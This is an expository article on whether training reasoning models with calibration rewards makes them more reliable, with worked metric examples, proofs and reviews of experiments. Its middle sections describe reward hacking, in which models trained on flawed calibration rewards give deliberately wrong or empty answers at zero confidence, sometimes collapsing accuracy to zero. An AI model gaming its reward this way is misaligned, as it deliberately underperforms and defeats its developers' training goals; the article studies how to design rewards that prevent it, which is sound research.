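# Does training reasoning models for calibration make them more reliable in general?

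## Calibration, reliability and the claim in question

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. If a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the service is calibrated at 70%. The notion comes from the forecasting literature, where it addresses how to interpret a predicted probability (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*). Researchers now apply it to language models, which can write a probability of being correct next to each answer.

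Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), a group at MIT, trained a language model with a reward for calibration as well as for correct answers. The abstract of their paper, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ends with the claim that "explicitly optimizing for calibration can produce more generally reliable reasoning models". They do not define "reliable" or "generally" in the abstract, so the claim could hold for some kinds of reliability but not others, or for quiz questions but not for a customer-service agent. Testing the claim therefore requires defining its terms, and this section starts with how developers train reasoning models and why people expect that training to go wrong.

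### What the usual reward pays for

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. DeepSeek-R1, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, is a well-known example. Developers make such models by reinforcement learning: the model produces many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm makes attempts with a high reward more likely in future. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scoring rule is an automatic check against a known answer. Write $y$ for the model's answer and $y^*$ for the reference answer. The reward is

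$$R(y, y^*) = 1 \text{ if } y \text{ matches } y^*, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1, whether it comes from a sound derivation or a lucky guess. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, so guessing has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance whenever $p > 0$.

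The same arithmetic applies to the tests developers use to compare finished models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that guessing is a dominant strategy whenever grading gives credit only for correct answers. They cite the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers nearly all of them, and more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

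Stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized confidence", is the probability of being correct that a model writes out along with its answer. Adding a line to the prompt can be enough to get it. In the simplest prompt they tried in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked the model to read the question and give an answer and its confidence in that answer. This number differs from the probabilities the model computes internally for each next word. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the last.

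RLVR's reward contains no term for stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence receives the same reward as a wrong answer given with 0.2. This alone does not show that training will raise stated confidence, but more than one group has found that models do become overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models become excessively confident in incorrect answers after RLVR. Overconfidence also existed before reasoning training, so RLVR is only one of its causes. When Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models of its time, the stated confidence values fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

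Overstated confidence can mislead the people and software that rely on it. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (MIT News, 2026) gives the example of a model that claims 95% certainty but is right half the time, which leaves users with no signal to seek a second opinion. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that downstream systems route answers by stated confidence, so a confidently wrong answer passes through the filter meant to catch it. To address this, Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which keeps the reward for correctness and subtracts a penalty for the gap between stated confidence and outcome.

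### Three measures and a worked example

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Model B gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are correct. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.3, and 15 of those are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

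$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Damani and colleagues use ten bins. Model A has one occupied bin, with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Model B has two occupied bins, with confidences 0.9 and 0.3, and the accuracy in each equals the confidence, so its ECE is also 0.

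The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence $q_i$ and outcome $c_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Model A scores $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. For Model B, the 50 confident answers contribute $45 \times 0.1^2 + 5 \times 0.9^2 = 4.5$ and the 50 doubtful ones contribute $15 \times 0.7^2 + 35 \times 0.3^2 = 10.5$, which averages to 0.15 over the 100 answers. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

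AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every pair is a tie for Model A, so it scores 0.5. Model B has $60 \times 40 = 2400$ pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 of them and 750 are ties, which gives $(1575 + 375)/2400$, or about 0.81. Ties matter a good deal here because language models tend to reuse a few round numbers for their confidence. The formula printed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for ties, so Model A would score 0 under it.

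| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0.6 on every answer) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model B (0.9 on half, 0.3 on half) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| A model that puts 1.0 on every answer, 60 correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both A and B are calibrated, but only B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) gives a formal version of this distinction. A prediction is calibrated if the average outcome, given the prediction, equals the prediction, and it does not discriminate at all if it always equals the overall average. Model A meets both conditions.

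Model A is also an instance of the base-rate predictor, an imaginary forecaster that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy on the test set. If that accuracy is $a$, its ECE is 0, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is

$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a).$$

For any calibrated model with accuracy $a$, the Brier score equals $a(1-a)$ minus the variance of its stated confidence. Model B's two confidence levels each lie 0.3 from their average, so the variance is 0.09 and the Brier score is $0.24 - 0.09 = 0.15$, as found above. All of B's advantage over A comes from giving different confidence levels to different questions.

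The base-rate predictor matters because it does well on calibration without using any information about individual questions. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing a forecaster's confidences with their average never raises the calibration error, on ECE or on the other standard measures they consider. For ECE, this is because overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in another add up when the bins are separate but cancel when all the predictions are in one bin. They give an extreme case in which the true chances are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an ECE near zero on a large sample, while one who reports each true chance exactly has an ECE of at least one third if every distinct number forms its own bin. Wider bins reduce this effect.

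ECE can therefore fall without the model getting any better at telling good answers from bad ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and puts 1.0 on every answer has an ECE of 0.40 and a Brier score of 0.40. If it only learns to write 0.6 instead, its ECE falls to 0 and its Brier score to 0.24. A Brier score below $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy, rules out this explanation. This is a demanding comparison, because the base-rate predictor is given the accuracy on the test set in advance and a real model facing new questions is not. A score above $a(1-a)$ does not prove the confidence worthless, because a model can rank its answers well and still state too much confidence in them.

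### Four things "reliable" can mean

In the most ordinary sense, a more reliable model is one that gives more correct answers. A model that goes from 60 right answers to 70 is more reliable in this sense, whatever confidence it reports. Rabanser and colleagues leave this sense out of their framework, which they draw from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, because they argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one reliable within its limits. Damani and colleagues include it. The summary in their introduction lists accuracy among the things that calibration training improves.

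Calibrated confidence on new tasks is closer to what RLCR trains for. It corresponds to part of what Rabanser and colleagues call predictability, which is whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. They are right to measure calibration and discrimination separately under that heading, because across the 15 models they tested, calibration improved noticeably in recent releases, while discrimination improved on only one of their two benchmarks.

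Reliability can also mean better decisions about when to answer. Selective answering means answering only when confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstaining or passing the question to someone else. Kalai and colleagues give the rule for setting the threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses $L$ points, then answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$. With $L = 3$ the threshold is 0.75. Model B then answers only its 50 confident questions and scores $45 - 3 \times 5 = 30$. Model A, whose confidence is always 0.6, abstains from everything and scores 0. The overconfident model, which gives 1.0 on every answer, attempts all 100 and scores $60 - 3 \times 40 = -60$. So calibration has some value even without discrimination, since Model A would also have scored $-60$ if it had answered everything. With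 $L = 1$, though, the threshold falls to 0.5, and Model A and the overconfident model both answer everything and score 20, while Model B scores 40. These scores assume that somebody applies the threshold, because a model can state a confidence of 0.3 and still give the answer.

Reliability can also mean consistency across repeated answers, since language models produce text partly at random and can answer the same question differently on different runs. Rabanser and colleagues estimate the success rate $\hat p$ on each task over several runs and average $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over tasks, which gives 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. A model that gets the same 60 questions right each time scores 1. A model with a 60% chance on every question scores 0.04, given enough runs to estimate the rates accurately. A constant confidence of 0.6 would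 be exactly right for this second model, so Model A's lack of discrimination is not always a fault in its self-assessment. Consistency also doesn't guarantee quality, since a model that always repeats the same mistake is perfectly consistent. Ordinary RLVR may even encourage this kind of consistency, because *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes that maximising average reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single output.

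Damani and colleagues examine a different kind of consistency, that of the confidences themselves. They ask whether repeated assessments of one answer give similar numbers, and whether the confidences for rival answers to one question add up to no more than 1. If a model gives one date for a battle a confidence of 0.8 on one run and another date 0.7 on the next, it fails the second test, because the two dates cannot both be right and their confidences add up to 1.5.

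Rabanser and colleagues include two further dimensions of reliability: robustness to rephrased instructions or failing tools, and safety, meaning that failures do limited harm. A well-calibrated model could lack either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

### How far use can lie from training

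Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. Suppose Model B takes a harder test and again puts 0.9 on 50 answers and 0.3 on the other 50, but now gets 30 and 5 of them right. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.25, and its Brier score is 0.23, slightly worse than the 0.2275 of a base-rate predictor at the new accuracy of 35%. Its AUROC is still about 0.77, so the ranking of its answers has mostly survived even though its confidence is now too high. Model A, which still puts 0.6 on every answer, would also have an ECE of 0.25 on this test, but its confidence doesn't rank the answers at all.

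Researchers call test data out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or kind of task than the training data. The term covers very different distances, and a result at one distance says little by itself about the next. Use can differ from training in at least these ways:

1. New questions of the same kind. The model meets questions that it has not seen, from the same collection as its training questions. This is the ordinary held-out test and does not count as OOD.
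2. A new dataset. Other people wrote the questions, perhaps at another level of difficulty, but the work is the same, as when a model that learned on one collection of mathematics problems faces another.
3. A new kind of task. A model learns its confidence on questions about supplied paragraphs and then has to judge its own algebra, where the mistakes have different causes.
4. A new form of answer. Four-way multiple choice gives a blind guess a 25% chance, and an open question gives it almost none. A page of prose may contain twenty claims, some true and some false, so that a single probability of being "correct" no longer has an obvious meaning.
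5. Multi-turn or tool-using work. The model acts over many steps, searches the web or changes a database, and a mistake early on alters everything after it. One of the benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues use, τ-bench, has a model serve simulated airline customers and issue refunds or change bookings, and the confidence in question is about the whole episode.

These differences can also occur together. The OOD tests in *Beyond Binary Rewards* include new datasets, new kinds of task and some changes in answer format, but they all consist of single questions with one checkable answer each, and none involves a conversation or a tool.

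## Why a calibration reward can keep a model accurate

RLCR rewards a model for calibration as well as accuracy, and the calibration reward could make the model less accurate. A model could earn that reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting low confidence in it, since the outcome of a deliberately wrong answer is the easiest to predict. Damani and colleagues raise this worry and prove that their reward avoids the problem, but some rewards that look very similar do teach models to answer wrongly on purpose.

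### The best response to the reward

With $q$ for the stated confidence and $c$ for the outcome (1 or 0), as in the Brier score, the RLCR reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, where $q$ is the model's confidence. At full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns $-1$. At zero confidence, both earn 0.

Now suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being correct. Its expected reward is

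$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The stated confidence $q$ appears only in the last term, so the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. At $p = 0.7$, a model that states a confidence of 0.7 receives an average reward of 0.49, while one that states 1.0 receives $0.49 - 0.09 = 0.40$.

The same formula also determines which answer the model should give. If a model is choosing between an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right and another with a 0.3 chance, and it states the true probability as its confidence, its expected reward is 0.49 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the likeliest answer and stating its true probability, which is Theorem 1 of Damani and colleagues. RLVR's expected reward of $p$ ranks the candidate answers in the same order.

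The two rewards do differ in how much they increase as accuracy improves. For a model with honest confidence, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 under RLCR, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under RLVR, each step adds 0.1. RLCR therefore gives a weaker incentive to improve on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong, although raising $p$ always increases the reward.

### When a wrong answer pays

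Without the correctness term, the reward is the Brier penalty, $-(q-c)^2$. An answer whose stated confidence equals its probability $p$ of being correct then scores $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is $-0.21$ at $p = 0.7$. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, scores 0, the maximum.

Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that RLVR had already trained to 63% accuracy on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. Accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect ECE and Brier score. Accuracy did not collapse when they applied the calibration reward only to the part of the output where the model assesses its answer, because the reward then did not train the answer itself.

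Keeping the correctness term isn't always enough. The log score is another proper scoring rule, with a penalty of $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If it replaces the Brier penalty, an honest answer has an expected reward of

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This is about 0.09 at $p = 0.7$, but $-0.19$ at $p = 0.5$ and $-0.31$ at $p = 0.3$. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets no bonus and no penalty, so its total of 0 beats an honest attempt at any question where $p$ is below about 0.65.

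Some calibration penalties can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one when the model doubts its answer. Suppose the model gives an answer 0.01 confidence and the answer is correct. The Brier penalty is 0.98, slightly less than the bonus of 1 for a correct answer. The log penalty is 4.6, so the model would have scored much higher with a wrong answer at the same confidence.

Damani and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let the reward be $\lambda c - S(q,c)$, where $S$ is a proper scoring rule for which lower is better and $\lambda$ is the bonus for a correct answer. A model that honestly states $q = p$ has an expected reward of

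$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0).$$

The slope of this function is

$$W'(p) = \lambda - [S(p,1) - S(p,0)].$$

The terms that contain the slope of $S$ cancel because $q = p$ already minimises the expected penalty, so a tiny change in confidence makes no difference there. Better answers therefore never get a lower expected reward, provided that $S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda$ for every $p$. This condition means that, at any given confidence, the penalty for a correct answer can't exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the bonus for being correct.

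For the Brier score, the difference is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough. RLCR uses a bonus of 1, the smallest that meets the condition for every $p$. If a developer doubled the Brier penalty and kept the bonus at 1, an honest answer would earn $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 0.5.

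The choice among bounded scoring rules matters less. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other bounded proper scoring rule. They leave out the log score because it is unbounded.

Damani and colleagues used a guessing game to test whether a model would find the loophole in the log score. A hidden process picks one of five options with unknown probabilities, and the model sees up to five past draws, then predicts the next one and states its confidence. After training with the Brier version, the model was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. After training with the log version, it gave the invalid answer $-1$ with a confidence of 0 on nearly every task, and its accuracy was zero. The prompt had told the model that it could answer $-1$ if it was really unsure, so it had help finding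 the loophole. On HotpotQA, where the prompt didn't offer that option, accuracy was 59.5% with the log version and 62.1% with the Brier version, and the researchers saw no sign of deliberate wrong answers.

### Rewards that a model cannot game

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards avoid this problem in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence $q$: $f(q)$ for a correct answer and $g(q)$ for a wrong one. A reward is "hackable" if a model can increase its reward by deliberately lowering its chance of being right.

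Under the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn a higher reward by being less accurate. A model that could be right 60% of the time earns $-0.24$ on average if it does its best and states a confidence of 0.6. Suppose it instead answers properly half the time, writes gibberish the other half and always states 0.3. Its accuracy halves to 30%, but its confidence is still calibrated and its average reward rises to $-0.21$.

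Tan and colleagues prove that a reward is non-hackable exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. The ratios $f'(q)/(q-1)$ and $g'(q)/q$ are equal at every confidence. This follows from requiring that honest confidence is a best choice, so that $p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$.
2. This common ratio is never positive. The reward for a correct answer then never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
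3. At the lowest confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If the ratio is strictly negative, a model maximizes its expected reward only by stating its honest confidence. RLCR has $f'(q) = 2(1-q)$ and $g'(q) = -2q$, so its ratio is $-2$ throughout, and both rewards equal 0 at $q = 0$. The plain correctness reward has a ratio of 0, so it passes the test, but the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states.

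The third condition replaces the bound in the MIT proof. For a model with honest confidence $p$, expected reward has slope $f(p) - g(p)$. This difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so it is enough to check it at the lowest confidence. The reward therefore doesn't have to be bounded. One of the tested rewards, the Brier-log hybrid, has $f(q) = q$ and $g(q) = q + \ln(1-q)$. It is non-hackable even though its penalty for confident errors has no limit, because that penalty applies only to wrong answers.

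These rewards also have a close connection to selective answering. Under the rule from Kalai and colleagues, an answering threshold of $t$ corresponds to an error cost of $t/(1-t)$ points. Imagine running a test with that cost at every threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, with the model answering whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$, and adding up the scores with a weight $w(t)$. The total is

$$f(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

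Tan and colleagues show that every non-hackable reward has this form, apart from constants added to $f$ and $g$. RLCR corresponds to the weight $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, which gives lenient tests more weight than strict ones. The hybrid weights all tests equally. A developer who picks a calibration reward therefore also chooses which error penalties matter most.

That choice affects only models that are not perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues place their non-hackable rewards on a spectrum by how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. The table gives the expected loss, calculated from their formulas, for an answer with a 0.7 probability of being correct.

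| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The hybrid penalizes claiming too much almost three times as heavily as claiming too little, so a model with an uncertain estimate of its chances scores better by erring on the low side.

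### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on three small models. Most of the results come from Qwen 2.5 3B, a model from Alibaba with about 3 billion parameters, which they trained separately on two mathematics collections and two versions of HotpotQA. In the modified version, they removed two of each question's ten paragraphs. Easy questions keep both paragraphs required for the answer, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither, so the model has to rely on what it has already learned. Of the two hackable rewards described above, "Brier-2" is correctness with a doubled Brier penalty, and "Log-1" is correctness with the log penalty.

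| Reward in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model gave about 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones with Brier-2 than with the correctness reward. With Log-1, it gave 68% and 90% fewer. The theory predicts larger losses on hard questions, because giving up earns more expected reward than trying only when the chance of success is low. It also predicts larger losses with Log-1, where giving up is better below a 0.65 chance of success, than with Brier-2, where the threshold is 0.5. These losses are proportional, though. In percentage points, Log-1 reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where the model had more right answers to lose.

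A developer could easily miss this failure because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a model may give up on only some questions while its overall accuracy still rises during training.

The theory doesn't predict when a model will exploit a hackable reward. Of the two mathematics collections, BigMath showed almost no loss of accuracy with Brier-2, even on the hardest third of the questions, where the model was right about 32% of the time. On DeepMath-103K, both Brier-2 and Log-1 reduced accuracy to zero at every level of difficulty. Log-1 also severely reduced accuracy on modified HotpotQA, although Damani and colleagues found no collapse with the same reward on a very similar dataset. Damani and colleagues used a larger model and different training settings, but neither group isolates the cause. Tan and colleagues leave the question to future work.

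A log penalty can be adjusted so that it doesn't lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues cut its weight to about a fifth and set a minimum stated confidence of 1/202. With that minimum, the penalty for giving a correct answer with low confidence can't exceed the bonus for being correct. Accuracy matched that of training with the correctness reward on all four datasets.

The non-hackable rewards mostly kept accuracy within about four points of that achieved with the correctness reward. The one large exception, which Tan and colleagues pass over when they describe the accuracies as largely similar, was the Brier-log hybrid on DeepMath-103K. It lowered accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy questions, from 39% to 23% on medium ones and from 42% to 29% on hard ones. That reward gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly, so the loss must have come from the training process. RLCR's own reward lowered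 accuracy by one to two points on the same data, a gap small enough to be chance.

Stated confidence mostly changed as expected from the spectrum. Models were most overconfident after training with the correctness reward and became less so towards the other end. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath-103K, which Tan and colleagues attribute to a high rate of badly formatted answers.

Some behaviour that counts as reward hacking here might be good elsewhere. A model that exploited a hackable reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When a HotpotQA question is missing both of the paragraphs needed to answer it, many users would prefer "Unknown" to a guess, but the grader counts it as wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should answer "not enough information" with full confidence or speculate with a confidence near zero.

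### What the theorem assumes

Damani and colleagues prove which output has the highest expected reward, but not that training will find it. Their result is therefore narrower than the claim in their abstract, which says they prove that the reward "yields models whose predictions are both accurate and well-calibrated". Reinforcement learning adjusts a model in small steps based on sampled attempts, and it can stall or go wrong, as it did with the hybrid on DeepMath-103K. Some researchers argue that updates that improve accuracy and updates that improve calibration interfere with each other. This is compatible with the theorem, because two goals can share an optimum and still conflict during training.

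The proof also treats $p$ as something the model can know. As Damani and colleagues note, an answer is either right or wrong once the model has written it, so $p$ can only describe the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information. The two models from the worked example in the previous section show what this means for the reward. Both are right on 60 of 100 questions. Averaged over a test, the RLCR reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score:

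- A model that puts 1.0 on every answer earns $0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20$.
- Model A, which puts 0.6 on every answer, earns $0.60 - 0.24 = 0.36$.
- Model B, which separates its likely answers from its doubtful ones, earns $0.60 - 0.15 = 0.45$.

The reward favours Model B's more informative confidence. But an overconfident model can raise its score from 0.20 to 0.36, nearly two thirds of the way to Model B's, by learning its average accuracy and stating that as its confidence in every answer. If it cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, 0.36 is the most it can earn at that accuracy.

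These sums also show that accuracy and calibration can trade off when models are imperfect. A model that is right on 67 questions and puts 0.67 on every answer earns $0.67^2 = 0.449$, which is slightly less than Model B earns with seven fewer right answers. The theorem rules out this trade-off only when a model has the correct probability for each candidate answer and can choose any of them. For a small model with limited capacity, a version with better confidence and slightly worse answers could earn a higher reward.

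If its assumptions hold, the theorem gives a good reason to expect no loss of accuracy, and in the MIT experiment accuracy on the training task stayed within about a point of RLVR. The theorem gives no reason to expect a gain in accuracy, because the best answer to every question is the same under RLVR and RLCR. It also gives no reason to expect calibration to transfer to other subjects. Training maximises the average reward over the training questions, so even a model that reached the optimum would have learned to estimate its chance of being correct on those questions. It could meet the theorem's conditions and still report 0.9 confidence in every answer in a subject it had never trained on.

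## What theory says about calibration on unfamiliar data

Model B stated the same confidences on the harder test described earlier, but it was no longer calibrated. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) defines calibration with respect to a particular distribution of questions, so a model can lose it when the distribution changes. Whether it does depends on what changed and on what determines the model's confidence.

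### When the mix changes and when the link changes

Suppose 50 of the 100 questions in the worked example are easy and 50 are hard, and both models get 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, while Model B assigns 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones.

A new test has 10 easy questions and 90 hard ones. Each model gets $9 + 27 = 36$ right. Model A still states 0.6, so its ECE is 0.24, equal to the drop in accuracy. Model B's ECE stays at 0 because 90% of its 0.9 answers and 30% of its 0.3 answers are still correct. But its AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.62 because most of its answers now share one confidence value. A model can therefore stay calibrated under a shift that makes its confidence less useful for ranking answers.

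Suppose success on hard questions also drops from 30% to 10%. Model B still gives them a confidence of 0.3, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.2 on 90% of its answers, and its ECE is 0.18.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE of A | ECE of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 easy, 90 hard | 36% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 10 easy, 90 hard, with hard success at 10% | 18% | 0.42 | 0.18 |

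Statisticians call a change in the mix of questions covariate shift if the chance of success on each kind of question stays the same, and they call a change in that chance concept shift. Model B stays calibrated under the covariate shift because its confidence tracks difficulty, which determines its chance of success. No rule for setting confidence stays calibrated under every concept shift. If hard questions look the same on two tests but the success rate is 0.3 on one and 0.1 on the other, the rule has to give them the same confidence on both tests, and that confidence will be wrong by at least 0.1 on one of them.

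*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that used easy questions to set a threshold for answering, then applied it to hard ones. When a score from the model's own probabilities defined "hard", the model abstained on every hard question, a result the paper describes as almost true by construction. When a different model's score defined "hard", a Qwen model answered some of the hard questions, with an error rate of 0.233, well above the intended limit. The threshold kept errors within that limit only when the model's own score reflected the difficulty.

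The problem predates chat models. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a classifier's probabilities using a single number fitted on held-out data. On images with 16 types of distortion at five strengths, its ECE was low when distortions were slight but rose significantly when they were strong. On shifted ad-click data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks held up best, but every method got worse as the shift grew. Those networks were small by current standards, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work in which larger models and larger pretraining datasets tended to improve calibration on shifted data.

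### Calibration in several domains at once

One response is to check calibration separately in several domains, meaning sources of data with their own distributions. Wald and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 0.9 chance of illness. At one hospital 85% of those patients are ill, and at another 95% are. If the hospitals contribute equally many such patients, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. The difference suggests that the classifier relies on what Wald and colleagues call a spurious correlation, a feature whose link to illness varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

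A model that is calibrated in each domain is also calibrated on any mixture of them. If, in every domain, 90% of the answers given with 0.9 confidence are correct, then 90% of them are correct in any mixture. Model B's result on the new mix follows from this because it was calibrated on the easy and hard questions separately, whereas Model A was calibrated only on the pool.

Wald and colleagues need much stronger assumptions to guarantee calibration in domains that are not mixtures of the training domains. Their main theorem assumes a linear classifier, input features that are normally distributed given the label, and unlimited data from each training domain. Some features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while $d$ spurious features have a relation that changes between domains. If the classifier is calibrated on more than $2d$ training domains (at least 21 for 10 spurious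 features), and these differ enough from one another, it must give the spurious features zero weight. It is then calibrated in every domain of this form, including unseen ones. Wald and colleagues regard the theorem as motivation for their method rather than a full justification.

Their experiments go beyond those assumptions, adding a penalty for calibration error in each training domain and testing neural networks on unseen domains. For a classifier of land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. For tumour detection at an unseen hospital, it rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. These are gains in accuracy, so they support a version of the claim that calibration training makes a model more reliable in general. But the training data came from several labelled domains. On the satellite task, a simple correction fitted to the pooled data raised accuracy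 only to 33.1%, while one that minimised the error in the worst domain raised it to 37.2%. On the tumour task, the two corrections did equally well.

A model that states the same confidence on every question can be calibrated in several domains only if its accuracy is the same in all of them, which is a good reason to train on domains of unequal difficulty. But a flexible model can learn to recognise each dataset and state its average accuracy there, say 0.8 on every question from one source and 0.4 on every question from another. It would be calibrated in both domains and on any mixture of them, but it would have no basis for choosing a number on a third dataset. The theorem's assumptions exclude this strategy, but a large language model could easily learn it.

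### Calibration on many overlapping groups

The training domains may not match the kinds of question on which a model's confidence is wrong. Suppose 30 of Model B's 50 hard questions are algebra, of which it gets 12 right, and 20 are history, of which it gets 3 right. Its confidence of 0.3 matches its success rate on hard questions as a whole, 15 out of 50, but is too low for algebra, where the rate is 0.4, and too high for history, where it is 0.15. On a test of only hard history questions, Model B's ECE would be 0.15. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) found that language models do have hidden regions of this kind.

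*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration, motivated by fairness. A predictor is multicalibrated with respect to a collection of groups if it is calibrated on every one of them. The groups can overlap, so one question can belong to "history", "hard" and "long" at once. For example, a lender could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community but would hurt the members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration forbids this if the collection includes those members as a group.

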